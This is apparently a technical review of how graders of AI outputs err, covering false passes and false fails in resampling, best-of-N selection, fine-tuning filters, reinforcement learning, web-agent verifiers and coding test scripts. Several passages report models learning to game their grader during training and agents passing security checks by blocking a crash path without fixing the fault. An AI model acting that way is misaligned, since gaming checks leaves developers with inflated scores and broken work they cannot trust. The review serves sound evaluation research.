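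Stroebl, Kapoor and Narayanan (2024) described this limit early, in *The Limits of Inference Scaling Through Resampling*. They let models retry short programming problems until the code passed each problem's original tests, then checked that code against a much larger hidden set. Unlimited retries could not raise a model's accuracy on the hidden tests above its pass precision, so in many cases a weaker model with unlimited attempts could not match a single attempt by GPT-4o.

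They also gave each right answer a value of 1, subtracted a penalty for each wrong one, and counted no answer as zero. With a penalty of 4, the best limit was five attempts or fewer for all four models they examined, even if computing were free. A limit helps because tasks vary in difficulty. Easy tasks pass within a few attempts, so later passes come mostly from hard tasks, where a pass is more likely to be false. If every task were equally hard, every pass would be equally likely to be right, and the best policy would be either to retry forever or not to try at all.

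The effect can be large. Suppose an agent has a 90% chance of solving half of its tasks on each attempt and a 1% chance of solving the others. With one attempt at each task, 83% of L's passes are right. With unlimited retries, every task eventually gets a pass, and only 52% are right. The share falls because the hard tasks now account for half of the passes instead of 16%, even though the agent and the grader have not changed.

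Iyengar (2026), in *Sample, Mix, or Verify?*, derives the exact success rate for a limited number of attempts, using the same reasoning as the table. With N attempts and an observed pass rate g, it is:

share of tasks answered correctly = pass precision × [1 − (1 − g)^N]

Iyengar also shows when false fails are the bigger problem. On SWE-bench Verified, a benchmark of real software faults, an agent fixed 32.5% of the issues with one attempt. Submitting only patches that a language-model grader rated at least 0.5 reduced this to 25.1%, because the grader rejected some correct patches and the agent had no second attempt. The most successful plan used no grader for one attempt, a lenient threshold for two, and a stricter one for four or more. This ranking assumes that a wrong answer is as bad as no answer. If wrong answers do more harm, a strict grader may be worth using even for a single attempt.

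Stroebl and colleagues found that weaker models produce more false passes, while Iyengar found that wrong programs from stronger models pass the same tests more often, from 1.5% for Vicuna-7B to 31% for GPT-4o. The findings probably differ because they use different denominators. Stroebl and colleagues' main results concern the share of passes that are wrong, and Iyengar's rate is the share of wrong programs that pass. If Vicuna-7B solved 10% of problems and GPT-4o 90%, and the tests failed no correct programs, Iyengar's rates would make about 12% of Vicuna's passes wrong but only 3% of GPT-4o's, because GPT-4o would produce far fewer wrong programs.

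### Choosing the best of several outputs

If the grader returns a score, the agent can submit its highest-scoring attempt. The two error rates at a single threshold then aren't enough to predict how often the submitted answer is right. Iyengar shows that as the number of attempts grows, the share of right answers approaches the precision among the highest-scoring outputs, which may be higher or lower than the precision among all outputs the grader would pass.

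According to *Test-time Verification via Optimal Transport* (2025), "ROC-n-reroll" by Dorner and colleagues (2025) describes how a grader's ROC curve governs the trade-off between accuracy and compute. The factor (1 − b) ÷ a gives some intuition for this, because it is the slope of a straight line from the plot's origin to the grader's point on the curve. With many attempts, the developer can use a very strict threshold, which puts that point near the origin, so accuracy depends on how steep the curve is where there are almost no false passes.

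That end of the curve is hard to measure. If a labelled set contains 100 bad outputs, a false-pass rate of 1% means the grader passed just one of them. *Checking the Checkers* (Gupta and Joshi, 2026), a survey of 58 studies of grader errors in training, also reports a theoretical result that measurements made with little compute can't predict the eventual limit.

A combined score from many graders can select answers better than pass/fail verdicts on one benchmark and worse on another. On MATH-500, a set of competition mathematics problems, Iyengar found that choosing the answer with the highest combined score was right 86% to 93% of the time, compared with about 81% for choosing among answers that language-model graders had passed. On GPQA, a set of graduate-level science questions, the combined score was right about 43% of the time, compared with 46% to 49% for a single pass/fail verdict.

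Selection also depends on telling good attempts from bad ones at the same task, which overall agreement doesn't measure. When Iyengar compared patches across all issues in SWE-bench Verified, a correct patch had a 79% chance of scoring higher than a wrong one, but the chance was only 75% when both patches were for the same issue. Part of the grader's apparent skill came from giving higher scores to patches for issues that the agent often solves. *Three Ways Classical Test Theory Can Mislead About LLM Judges* (Zhu, 2026) cites Landesberg's finding that a grader's overall agreement with people can mispredict the quality of best-of-N selection.

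Asking more graders does not always help. Iyengar compared one verdict from a randomly chosen grader with the majority of nine such verdicts. On MATH-500, using the majority raised the pass rate for right answers from 93.1% to 95.5%, but it also raised the pass rate for wrong answers from 50.7% to 53.4%. The ceiling on quality falls whenever false passes grow by a larger factor than correct passes, as they did here. A third of the wrong answers got a pass from at least six of the eight graders, so more votes repeated the mistake. On GPQA, where the graders' mistakes overlapped less, nine votes cut the false-pass rate by a quarter and raised the share of right answers by 4.8 points with 64 attempts.

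### Filtering runs for fine-tuning

To collect 1,000 training runs on the tasks with a 10% success rate, a developer needs about 4,200 attempts with L or 8,300 with S. Of those 1,000 runs, 600 are wrong with L and 300 with S. False fails waste compute, and if they fall on one kind of good work, the training set will have no examples of it.

How much the wrong runs matter depends on whether the grader's errors are random or repeatable. A random error could happen on any output, while a repeatable error happens whenever an output has a particular feature. Suppose, as an idealisation, that the trained model produces the same mix of right and wrong runs as its training set, and that the developer then filters the new runs and trains the model again.

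| S's errors | True success rate after one round | After two rounds | Observed pass rate after one round |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random | 70% | 98% | 60% |
| Repeatable | 70% | 70% | 100% |

If false passes are random, further training makes wrong runs rarer, because the grader catches most of them in the next round. If the errors are repeatable, the model learns only from kinds of output that always pass, including wrong ones. S's false-pass rate on the new runs is then 100% instead of 4%, and further rounds change nothing. The developer sees a perfect pass rate from a model that is wrong 30% of the time. With L, random errors would make the model correct on 40% of runs after the first round, 80% after the second and 96% after the third, while repeatable errors would keep it at 40%.

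Real models generalise from their training data instead of copying its proportions, so the table shows the direction of the effect but doesn't predict its size. Stroebl and colleagues suggest that weak models and imperfect graders can't together produce good enough data to train competitive reasoning models, but they did not test this.

One experiment in Gupta and Joshi's survey suggests that even a small share of bad runs in the training data can lead a model to game its grader. The researchers fine-tuned six models on a set of runs, 1.2% of which gamed the grader. During later reinforcement learning, two of the six began gaming it within 100 steps and their true performance collapsed, while the other four gamed it little or not at all. Filtering the runs by true success instead of the grader's verdict removed the problem.

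### The reward gap in reinforcement learning

If a pass gives a reward of 1 and a fail gives 0, the average reward is 1 − b for a right output and a for a wrong one, where a is the false-pass rate and b is the false-fail rate. The difference is 1 − a − b, which is J. Group relative policy optimisation (GRPO), a common training method, has the model attempt each problem several times and reinforces the attempts that score above the group's average. If false passes raise the reward of every attempt in a group equally, they therefore don't change which attempts are reinforced.

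Rad, Filom and colleagues (2026) worked out in *Rate or Fate?* that when errors are random, the model improves if J is positive, drifts if J is zero, and gets worse if J is negative. They tested this by training a three-billion-parameter model on about 10,000 Python problems and randomly reversing some of the test scripts' verdicts. Before training, the model solved 12.8% of the validation problems.

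| J | False-pass rate | False-fail rate | Problems solved after training |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.0 | 0% | 0% | 20.8% |
| 0.7 | 20% | 10% | 18.6% |
| 0.3 | 0% | 70% | 16.0% |
| 0.3 | 70% | 0% | 14.6% |
| 0.0 | 50% | 50% | 13.4% |
| −0.1 | 60% | 50% | 0.2% |

The results follow the order of J. However, of the two graders with a J of 0.3, the one that makes only false passes does worse. Rad and colleagues say their theory supports this result because it predicts different speeds late in training. But the theory predicts the faster speed for the grader that did worse.

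Another part of the theory fits better. GRPO divides rewards by their standard deviation within the group, so a pass counts for more when passes are rare. In Rad and colleagues' equations, the speed of learning on a problem, as a fraction of the speed with a perfect grader, equals the phi coefficient at the model's current success rate on that problem. At a success rate of 12.8%, phi is 0.52 for the grader with only false fails and 0.23 for the one with only false passes. The model should therefore learn more than twice as fast early on with the grader that makes only false fails.

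The same calculation gives L a phi of 0.56 and S a phi of 0.74 on problems that the model solves 10% of the time, and the two values swap on problems it solves 90% of the time. The model should therefore learn faster with a strict grader at the start of training and with a lenient one near the end. These equations assume large groups. Rad and colleagues used groups of eight. At a success rate of 12.8%, the 70% false-fail rate would leave about three quarters of those groups with no passes, and the model learns nothing from a group whose verdicts are all the same.

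*The Illusion of Diversity* (2026) found the same asymmetry at lower error rates. It measured average accuracy on six benchmarks for a 1.5-billion-parameter model trained three times under each condition.

| Added errors | Accuracy with GRPO | Accuracy with the paper's own method |
|---|---|---|
| None | 48.4% | 50.6% |
| 5% false fails | 48.2% | 50.3% |
| 10% false fails | 47.8% | 49.9% |
| 5% false passes | 47.6% | 49.6% |
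| 10% false passes | 46.8% | 48.8% |

With both methods, a false-pass rate of 5% did more damage than a false-fail rate of 10%. However, the differences are small, and there were only three runs.

Neither experiment found false fails more harmful than false passes. Gupta and Joshi also conclude that false passes do more harm at the same J, but they base this on Rad and colleagues' experiment alone. Phi predicts that false passes would do more harm than false fails when training small models that fail most problems, so an experiment with a model that already solves most of its training problems would better test whether the asymmetry is general.

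Some models can learn even when many of their rewards are randomly wrong. Gupta and Joshi describe a study that reversed the rewards on 40% of the training questions. Qwen2.5-7B's score on MATH-500 still rose from 4.8% to 72.0%, compared with 75.9% when it was trained with correct rewards. But in the same study, Llama-3.1-8B collapsed when only 30% of the rewards were reversed, which corresponds to a J of 0.4. A positive J therefore doesn't guarantee that training will succeed, even when the errors are random.

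### Repeatable errors

J averages over all wrong outputs, so it can hide a small group that always passes. If 2% of wrong outputs always pass and the grader makes no other errors, J is 0.98. But those 2% earn the same reward as right outputs, so training reinforces them just as strongly. Random false fails make this worse. With S's false-fail rate of 16%, a right output earns 0.84 on average, while a wrong output that always passes earns 1.

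Gupta and Joshi report that Egashira and colleagues tested this by training a model on arithmetic problems with a grader that wrongly passed any output containing a chosen feature. With one feature, the model's accuracy ended at 0.6%, compared with 85.6% under a correct grader. With another, it levelled off at 64.3%. When the feature earned a false pass only half the time, the model did not learn to use it. The damage depended on how often the model already produced the feature and how much extra reward the feature earned.

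Some repeatable false passes do not have this effect. In another study in the survey, incomplete tests for short programs inflated the training reward but did not change accuracy on new problems. False passes also did not become more common over 800 training steps. The errors depended on which problems had weak tests, and the model apparently found no general way to benefit from them.

Repeatable false fails are often less harmful because a model can learn to give right answers in a form that the grader accepts. But if the grader fails every answer in some area, the model can't learn there at all. False fails are especially harmful on hard tasks, where right answers are already rare. If the model solves a task 2% of the time, about 15% of groups of eight attempts contain a right answer. With a false-fail rate of 70%, only about 5% of groups contain a right answer that passes. Gupta and Joshi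 cite one grader that failed 49.0% of right answers to the hardest quarter of problems but only 0.6% of those to the easiest quarter. An average false-fail rate can therefore badly understate how many right answers are rejected on hard problems, where the model has most to learn.

Correcting false fails also takes relatively little computation. In one audit of 226,000 answers that a rule-based grader had rejected, 38.5% were right. Sending only the rejected answers to a small language model for a second opinion improved the trained model by 2.6 to 2.8 points and made each training step 6% slower. However, the second grader can introduce false passes, and the study did not report how many.

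*Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable yet Noisy Rewards under Imperfect Verifiers* (2025) corrects the rewards instead of the grader. One version applies the Rogan-Gladen correction to each reward, and another uses only the false-fail rate. With random errors added at rates of 10% for false passes and 20% for false fails, both versions did better than uncorrected training and came close to training with correct rewards. According to Gupta and Joshi, nobody has tested either version against false passes that a model can learn to produce. The average false-pass rate does not show which passes are false, so there is little reason to expect the correction to work in that case.

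The survey also notes that researchers disagree on whether to choose a training grader by its pass precision or by J. J and phi are reasonable guides if the errors are random. If the model can learn to repeat a false pass, measuring J or pass precision before training gives little protection, and the developer needs to know what the false passes have in common.

### What a citation grader would reward

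*Do You Need a Frontier Model as a Citation Verifier?* (Leung, Lumer and colleagues, 2026) shows how much this choice matters for graders that developers might use today. The researchers tested eight language models on 624 pairs of a claim and its cited source. Each model judged whether the source was relevant and whether it supported the claim. The researchers had inserted errors into many of the claims, so the source supported the claim in only 18.4% of the pairs.

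Besides F1 and kappa, they report the false-fail rate, the false-pass rate and pass-rate drift, which is the grader's pass rate minus the true one. Two graders with almost the same F1 on support differ greatly on the other measures. In the table, every figure below the false-fail rate is derived from the published scores.

| Support verdicts | GPT-5.4-mini | GPT-OSS-120B |
|---|---|---|
| F1 | 0.67 | 0.65 |
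| Cohen's kappa | 0.58 | 0.59 |
| False-fail rate | 18.3% | 47.0% |
| False-pass rate | 14% | 2% |
| Pass-rate drift | +8 points | −7 points |
| Pass precision | 57% | 84% |
| Youden's J | 0.68 | 0.51 |

Using GPT-5.4-mini as the grader in training would reward about one unsupported citation in seven. GPT-OSS-120B would reward very few of them, but would also deny reward to nearly half of the supported ones. Leung and colleagues expect a lenient grader to encourage bad citations, and a strict one to make the model hedge too much or cite too little, but they did not train a model to test this.

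GPT-5.4-mini has the higher J, and GPT-OSS-120B has the higher pass precision. Phi is about 0.60 for both, so a model should learn at about the same speed from either grader if their errors were random. GPT-OSS-120B seems the safer choice because it passes only 2% of bad citations, compared with 14% for GPT-5.4-mini, so a model has less opportunity to find a false pass it can repeat.

Leung and colleagues conclude that graders' main failing when judging support is being too strict, and that developers should correct this before trying to catch more fabrications. That fits GPT-OSS-120B, which made about 54 false fails and 12 false passes, but not GPT-5.4-mini, which made about 21 false fails and 71 false passes.

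All eight graders were too strict about relevance, with pass rates between 42.9% and 72.0% compared with a true rate of 79.3%. The published scores imply that Claude Sonnet 4.6 failed about 46% of the relevant sources and passed about 1% of the irrelevant ones. The benchmark is a single long report, so these rates may be different on ordinary citations.

### False-pass rates that rise under selection

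A developer usually measures a grader's false-pass rate on a fixed set of outputs, but selection changes the outputs it grades. Retrying sends it more attempts at the tasks the agent can't solve. On programming-contest problems, Iyengar found that the tests passed no wrong programs for most problems but many for a few. Given enough attempts, an agent that can't solve one of those few will almost certainly submit a wrong program that passes the tests. Best-of-N selection favours outputs that the grader overrates, and training makes such outputs more common.

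A grader's false-pass rate can also rise when the models it grades are stronger, even if they weren't trained against it. Gupta and Joshi cite a grader without a reference answer whose false-pass rate rose from 32% to 83% as the models it graded became stronger.

If a grader returns a score, setting a separate threshold for each model can partly correct a tendency to pass more wrong answers from larger models. Iyengar compared wrong answers from models with 70 billion and eight billion parameters. At a fixed threshold, 16 of 19 graders passed the larger model's wrong answers more often. After he reset the threshold for each model so that 90% of its right answers passed, only nine of the 19 did, which is about what chance would produce. This correction isn't possible with a test script that returns only pass or fail, because it has no threshold.

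There is less direct evidence from training. When researchers trained a model on medical questions with a weak grader, the share of newly credited rubric criteria that the grader had credited wrongly rose from 39% to 65%. There was no such trend with a strong grader. Gupta and Joshi regard a general rise in such errors during training as a hypothesis for graders that have a reference answer, because nearly all published error rates come from fixed sets of outputs. They recommend measuring the false-pass and false-fail rates on the model's own outputs at the start and end of training, and tracking a trusted measure of success alongside the reward. If the reward keeps rising while the trusted measure stalls or falls, the model is probably learning to produce false passes.

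## Measured errors in graders of AI agents

Web agents carry out tasks in a browser, such as finding a classified advert or changing a record on a company's help desk. *AGENTREWARDBENCH* (Lù, Kazemnejad and colleagues, 2025) contains 1,302 runs by agents built on four language models, covering 351 tasks from five benchmarks. A team of six experts labelled the runs as successes or failures. On runs that a second annotator also labelled, the two agreed 89.3% of the time. Later researchers have used these labels to test newer graders and have disputed some of the labels.

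### Lenient models and strict scripts

Lù and colleagues checked 12 language-model graders and the benchmarks' own test scripts. No language-model grader had a pass precision above 70%. The scripts were more precise, but they passed only 55.9% of the runs that experts labelled successful.

| Grader | Pass precision | True successes passed | False-pass rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Benchmarks' own scripts | 83.8% | 55.9% | 4% |
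| GPT-4o, reading the final page as text | 69.8% | 83.1% | 14% |
| Qwen2.5-VL, reading the final page as text | 64.3% | 89.8% | 19% |
| NNetNav, reading a summary of the run | 52.5% | 82.4% | 28% |

*The Art of Building Verifiers for Computer Use Agents* (Rosset, Sharma and colleagues, 2026) reports that 27% of the runs (356 of 1,302) had a success label. The false-pass rates in the table can be calculated from that share and the other two columns.

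Lù and colleagues take a precision of 70% to mean that 30% of runs are "erroneously marked as successful", but GPT-4o's false passes were about 10% of all runs.

GPT-4o and the scripts had nearly the same raw accuracy, about 85%, but like L and S, they erred in opposite directions. For every 100 runs that truly succeeded, GPT-4o made about 17 false fails and 36 false passes, while the scripts made about 44 false fails and 11 false passes. They therefore break even when a false pass costs 27 ÷ 25, or about 1.1, times as much as a false fail. Above that ratio, the scripts are the better choice, at least on tasks where a script exists.

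Lù and colleagues chose pass precision as their main metric because developers fine-tune agents on the runs that pass or use the verdicts as rewards, so a false pass adds a bad example to training. They treat the share of true successes passed as secondary because a false fail only discards a good run. This choice is sensible for training, but pass precision stayed at or below 70% partly because the 2025 agents failed so often. With the same two error rates, GPT-4o would have a pass precision of about 93% for an agent that succeeded 70% of the time.

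Results on WebArena, a set of tasks on copies of real websites, show that both kinds of grader also distorted the agents' success rates.

| Agent | Experts | GPT-4o as grader | Scripts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 55.1% | 64.1% | 30.8% |
| GPT-4o | 42.3% | 50.0% | 25.6% |
| Qwen2.5-VL | 33.3% | 52.6% | 29.5% |
| Llama 3.3 | 22.4% | 27.6% | 18.4% |

The scripts shrank Claude's lead over Qwen from 22 points to 1. Both graders put Qwen ahead of GPT-4o, although experts had GPT-4o 9 points ahead. The percentages are consistent with about 78 runs per agent, so Qwen's false leads are only two or three runs and are less informative than the sizes of the errors. As a grader, GPT-4o overstated Qwen's success rate by 19 points and its own by 8, which is the opposite of self-preference.

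The language models often failed because they relied on the agent's account of its actions. When a user asked for the cheapest cereal with a character on the box, one agent put the right cereal in the shopping cart and stopped, but the grader wrote that the agent had purchased it. The scripts made a different kind of mistake, as when one required the exact answer "Acadia National Park" and rejected a full sentence that named the park.

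### Newer models on the same runs

*To Jev or Not to Jev* (Subramanian, 2026) tested 18 newer graders on 292 of these runs, 92 of which had a success label. Four were generative language models. The others were decision models, which return a probability for a yes-or-no question without writing text. All 18 received the task, the agent's actions and shortened reasoning, and the text of the final page, but no screenshots. The error counts in the table were calculated from the published precision and recall.

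| Grader | Pass precision | True successes passed | False passes (of 200 failures) | False fails (of 92 successes) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5.5, with reasoning | 89.3% | 54.3% | 6 | 42 |
| Claude Haiku 5.5 | 88.9% | 34.8% | 4 | 60 |
| GPT-5.6, with reasoning | 81.1% | 65.2% | 14 | 32 |
| GPT-5.6, without reasoning | 77.3% | 63.0% | 17 | 34 |
| Kev-4B, a small decision model | 65.3% | 88.0% | 43 | 11 |

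The generative models make far fewer false passes than GPT-4o did in 2025, but they now reject between a third and two thirds of true successes. The two studies are not directly comparable, because Subramanian used a smaller sample with a different mix of benchmarks.

Choosing by precision alone, as the 2025 study recommends, would leave Opus and Haiku practically tied, although Opus passed 50 of the true successes and Haiku only 32. F1 would select Kev-4B, which scores 75.0% compared with 72.3% for GPT-5.6 with reasoning. Expected cost gives a different answer for each range of cost ratios:

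| Cost ratio | Cheapest option |
|---|---|
| Below 0.07 | Pass every run |
| 0.07 to 0.7 | Kev-4B |
| 0.7 to 1.25 | GPT-5.6, with reasoning |
| 1.25 to 8.3 | Opus 5.5 |
| Above 8.3 | Fail every run |

Haiku never has the lowest cost of these options. Failing every run costs less at the high cost ratios where Haiku's few false passes might be an advantage.

Kev-4B has a high F1 because its pass threshold of 0.5 makes it lenient. Subramanian also compared the graders by AUROC, which doesn't depend on a threshold. AUROC is the chance that a grader scores a randomly chosen success higher than a randomly chosen failure. Kev-4B's AUROC was 0.887, significantly below Opus's 0.933. When Subramanian raised Kev-4B's threshold until its precision matched that of GPT-5.6 with reasoning, Kev-4B passed only 29.3% of the true successes, while GPT-5.6 passed 65.2%. The generative models also return probabilities,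 so a developer who finds Opus too strict could try lowering its threshold before switching to a weaker grader.

The experts also recorded whether each agent had caused unwanted side effects or repeated itself. The generative graders had F1 scores of 84% to 90% on repetition but only 27% to 34% on side effects. Only 19 runs had a side effect, so the side-effect scores are imprecise. Even so, a grader with good error rates on task success may miss side effects.

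### How the Universal Verifier grades a run

Rosset and colleagues, from Microsoft Research and the browser company Browserbase, built a grader for web agents that aims to make almost no false passes. They call it the Universal Verifier. It works in several steps:

1. A language model writes a rubric from the task alone, before it sees the run. In earlier versions the same call wrote and scored the rubric, and the model tended to write criteria that suited what the agent had done.
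2. The model rates how relevant each screenshot is to each criterion and keeps the most relevant few for every criterion.
3. It scores the criteria once from the agent's text and again with the screenshots. A difference between the two scores can reveal that the agent invented something. Where text and screenshots conflict, the screenshots count.
4. It looks for side effects that nobody requested, such as a product left in a shopping cart.
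5. It passes the run if a reasonable user would consider the task done.

The grader made 65 language model calls for one typical run with 47 screenshots. It returns a separate process score for how well the agent worked, so an agent blocked by a login page can score well on process and still fail the task.

Two older graders served as comparisons. WebVoyager's grader gives a language model the agent's final answer and all the screenshots, or the most recent ones if there are too many. WebJudge selects the screenshots most relevant to the task as a whole and reads the list of actions, but not the final answer.

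Rosset and colleagues tested the graders on two sets of runs by Fara-7B, a small web agent. Microsoft's annotators labelled 140 runs, and outside annotators managed by Browserbase labelled 106.

| Grader and model | Internal: false-pass rate | Internal: false-fail rate | Internal: kappa | Browserbase: false-pass rate | Browserbase: false-fail rate | Browserbase: kappa |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
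| WebVoyager, GPT-4o | 0.45 | 0.24 | 0.31 | 0.60 | 0.12 | 0.13 |
| WebVoyager, GPT-5.2 | 0.10 | 0.44 | 0.43 | 0.28 | 0.18 | 0.36 |
| WebJudge, o4-mini | 0.22 | 0.33 | 0.44 | 0.40 | 0.12 | 0.26 |
| WebJudge, GPT-5.2 | 0.07 | 0.57 | 0.33 | 0.26 | 0.29 | 0.31 |
| Universal Verifier, GPT-5.2 | 0.01 | 0.32 | 0.64 | 0.08 | 0.31 | 0.58 |

On these figures, the Universal Verifier has the lowest expected cost of any grader in the table unless a false fail costs about four times as much as a false pass. But it rejects nearly a third of the good runs, an error that the "near zero" false-pass rate claimed in the abstract does not measure.

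The abstract also compares that rate with at least 45% for WebVoyager and 22% for WebJudge, but those figures come from the older models. With GPT-5.2, which the Universal Verifier uses, their false-pass rates on the internal runs drop to 10% and 7%. The Universal Verifier's own rate of 1% on the internal runs is probably optimistic, because the developer used those runs to improve it over 32 experiments. Its 8% rate on the Browserbase runs is a better guide to new tasks, though still for the same small agent.

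### A stronger model with a lower kappa

Changing WebJudge's model from o4-mini to GPT-5.2 reduced its false-pass rate on the internal runs from 0.22 to 0.07, but raised its false-fail rate from 0.33 to 0.57. Kappa fell from 0.44 to 0.33. A developer would therefore choose o4-mini based on kappa alone but GPT-5.2 based on the false-pass rate alone.

The published accuracies imply that about 58% of the internal runs were true successes, or 81 of 140. The change therefore adds about 19 false fails and avoids about nine false passes:

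break-even cost ratio = (0.24 × 81) ÷ (0.15 × 59) ≈ 2.2

GPT-5.2 is worth using instead of o4-mini if a false pass costs more than 2.2 times as much as a false fail. GPT-5.2 also has higher pass precision (about 89%, compared with 81% for o4-mini), so someone who collects runs for fine-tuning might prefer it despite its lower kappa. Someone who compares agents would prefer o4-mini, because its J is higher (0.45, compared with 0.36 for GPT-5.2).

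On the Browserbase runs, the same change has a break-even ratio of about 0.23, so GPT-5.2 is the better choice even if a false fail costs four times as much as a false pass. The ratio is low mainly because the agent succeeded in only 17 of the 106 runs (about 16%), which leaves few good runs for a strict grader to reject. Changing the success rate to 16% while keeping the internal error rates would lower the break-even ratio from 2.2 to about 0.3.

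Rosset and colleagues say that GPT-5.2 modestly improves the older graders' kappa. This is true in three of the four comparisons, but not for WebJudge on the internal runs. They conclude that the Universal Verifier's advantage comes from its design. The table supports this for the internal runs, where the Universal Verifier makes fewer false passes and fewer false fails than either older grader does with the same model.

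### Raising kappa without adding false passes

Rosset and colleagues also let an AI research agent, built with Claude Code, revise the grader's prompts and code. The agent had to raise kappa and undo any change that increased the false-pass rate. Starting with empty prompts, it reached a kappa of about 0.55 in 5% of the time the human developer took to reach about 0.7. Starting from the developer's best version, it tried ten revisions and kept four. It undid four because they added false passes and two because kappa fell.

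The rule corrects a weakness of kappa, which can rise despite extra false passes if there are enough correct verdicts elsewhere. But the rule goes to the other extreme and excludes any change that adds even one false pass, however many false fails it would eliminate. The same preference led to the choice of GPT-5.2 for the Universal Verifier, although GPT-5.1 had a higher kappa with a fixed rubric (0.74, compared with 0.68). On the internal runs, GPT-5.1 made about seven false passes and 11 false fails, while GPT-5.2 made no false passes and about 23 false fails. GPT-5.2 is the better choice only if a false pass does more than 12 ÷ 7, or about 1.7, times as much harm as a false fail.

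The agent also had very few errors on which to judge its revisions. It undid two revisions because the false-pass rate on process verdicts reached 5.88%, or two false passes among 34 failures, while the unrevised version typically made one. Kappa for task success varied between 0.64 and 0.71 with no change to the prompts. After measuring this variation, the agent accepted a revision that it had earlier undone for lowering kappa. With so few failures, a rule that forbids any increase in the false-pass rate will reject some harmless revisions by chance, and it can accept harmful ones that happen to produce fewer false passes than usual in the test run.

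### Annotators who changed their labels

The error rates on the Browserbase runs depend heavily on which human labels are treated as correct. At least two annotators first judged each run from the task, the unscored rubric and a record of what the agent did. They then saw the Universal Verifier's verdict and reasoning and said whether they agreed. The paper reports the verifier's results against the labels from before and after annotators saw its verdict, and the counts in this table are calculated from those results.

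| | Labels before seeing the verdict | Labels after seeing the verdict |
|---|---|---|
| Runs labelled successful | 29 | 17 |
| Correct passes | 11 | 11 |
| False passes | 4 | 4 |
| False fails | 18 | 6 |
| False-fail rate | 62% | 35% |
| Cohen's kappa | 0.39 | 0.63 |

The grader's verdicts are the same in both columns. Its false-fail rate nearly halved because the annotators changed their labels. They revised 34 of their individual judgements (16.6%), 31 of them from success to failure.

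The paper's main results use the revised labels and average three runs of the grader, which gives a false-fail rate of 31% and a kappa of 0.58. The false-fail rate of 35% and kappa of 0.63 apparently describe the one set of verdicts that the annotators saw. Under the original labels, the false-fail rate was 62%, which neither average shows.

Some of the revisions were clearly justified. One annotator had credited an agent for setting the right filters in a search for the cheapest certified used Porsche 911, but the Universal Verifier found a cheaper car in the filtered results, which anyone can check against the screenshots. However, 33 of the 34 revisions moved towards the grader's verdict, and some annotators may have deferred to its detailed explanation. Fresh labels from people who had seen the evidence but not the verdict would help to distinguish deference from justified corrections.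 The true false-fail rate on these runs is probably between 35% and 62%.

The revised labels also make the comparison with WebVoyager and WebJudge less fair, because annotators read the Universal Verifier's arguments before settling on the labels but didn't read the other graders' arguments.

Rosset and colleagues conclude that their grader agrees with humans as often as humans agree with each other. With the original labels, this is true of raw agreement, which was 79% between the grader and the majority label and 80% between pairs of annotators. It is not true of kappa, which corrects for chance agreement and was 0.39 for the grader and 0.57 for the annotators. The grader passed about 15 runs, while 29 were labeled as passes. When a grader passes so few runs, much of its agreement with the labels is expected by chance.

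### Disputed successes in the older benchmark

Stricter labels would also change the results on the 2025 benchmark. An expert working with Rosset and colleagues re-examined 30 runs that the agent had ended on its own and the original annotators had labeled successes, and judged eight of them failures. In one of the eight, the agent was supposed to open the item pictured with a desktop screenshot but chose one with a phone screenshot.

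The expert rejected 27% of the success labels, which the paper incorrectly calls a false-positive rate. With a sample of only 30, the share in all such runs could plausibly be anywhere from 14% to 44%.

If a quarter of the success labels are wrong, the strict graders in Subramanian's study look better than their scores suggest. Opus 5.5 failed 42 of the 92 runs labelled as successes, a false-fail rate of 46%. If 25 of those 92 runs were really failures and Opus failed all 25, it would have made 17 false fails on 67 true successes, a rate of 25%. This is the most favourable case for Opus, since it may have passed some of the disputed runs.

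Part of the disagreement may come from different definitions of success. Lù and colleagues record success and side effects as separate labels, while Rosset and colleagues fail a run with an unrequested side effect even if the agent achieved the goal. A grader that follows one definition will appear to make errors when judged by the other. A team therefore needs labels that follow its own definition before it compares published error rates.

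### The same grader on a stronger agent

In a larger comparison, Rosset and colleagues then checked the graders that three benchmarks normally use against the Universal Verifier. On WebVoyager's tasks, the benchmark's own grader passed 74.6% of Fara-7B's runs and 90.6% of a GPT-5-based agent's runs, while the Universal Verifier passed 37.9% and 71.0%. If the Universal Verifier's verdicts are treated as correct, the benchmark's grader had false-pass rates of 60% and 72%.

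Those two rates are too high if the Universal Verifier rejects many good runs. The Rogan-Gladen correction, using the verifier's error rates from either labelled set, puts Fara-7B's true success rate at about 49% to 55%. That is well above 37.9% but far below the 74.6% from the benchmark's own grader, which seems to be very lenient.

For the GPT-5 agent, the same correction gives a success rate above 100%. The Universal Verifier's false-fail rate on this agent's runs could be at most 29% if the agent succeeded at every task, and the limit is lower if it sometimes failed. The grader therefore probably wrongly fails a smaller share of GPT-5's successes than of Fara-7B's, which would exaggerate GPT-5's lead in the uncorrected scores. The reason may be that a stronger agent leaves clearer evidence of what it did.

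### Test scripts that reject correct code

Developers usually grade coding agents by running tests. In February 2026, OpenAI audited 138 problems that models often failed to solve in SWE-bench Verified, a benchmark of real software faults. It found that at least 82 of them (59.4%) had tests that reject correct solutions.

OpenAI picked problems with many failures, so the share with flawed tests is likely to be lower elsewhere. The 138 problems make up 27.6% of the benchmark, so flawed tests affect at least 16% of the whole set. A flawed test may reject one correct solution and accept another, so neither share of flawed tests is a false-fail rate. Calculating that rate would require collecting correct solutions and counting how many of them fail. A narrow test can also favour agents that happen to write a fix the way the original developers did, so the errors may not cancel out when two agents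 attempt the same problems.

Problems with running the tests can also cause false fails. *On the Reliability of LLM-Based Vulnerability Patching Benchmarks* (Le, Shi and Xing, Northwestern University, 2026) describes agents that added their own tests to a file. When the evaluation later tried to add the maintainers' tests to the same file, the two conflicted and the benchmark recorded a correct patch as a failure. Stalled commands and time limits that were too short for large projects also caused false fails. These failures look the same as wrong patches in the results, so a developer has to read the logs to find them.

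### Patches that only stop the crash

Le and colleagues mainly studied false passes. Many benchmarks of security patches run the patched program on an input known to crash the original, and pass the patch if the crash no longer occurs. An agent can pass this check by blocking the path to the crash without fixing the fault.

The researchers collected 112 past bugs from 84 open-source projects and, for each bug, the tests that maintainers had added with the real fix. They graded each patch in four stages. The patched program had to compile, survive ten attempts to trigger the crash, pass the project's existing tests, and then pass the maintainers' new ones.

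A bug in the programming language PHP shows why the last stage matters. The `range()` function crashed when given a number and an empty list. The maintainers fixed this by correcting how the function recognises its inputs. Another plausible patch returns an error whenever either input isn't text. Both patches stop the crash and pass the existing tests, but the second also rejects a number paired with a number written as text, which PHP is supposed to accept. Only the maintainers' new test catches this mistake.

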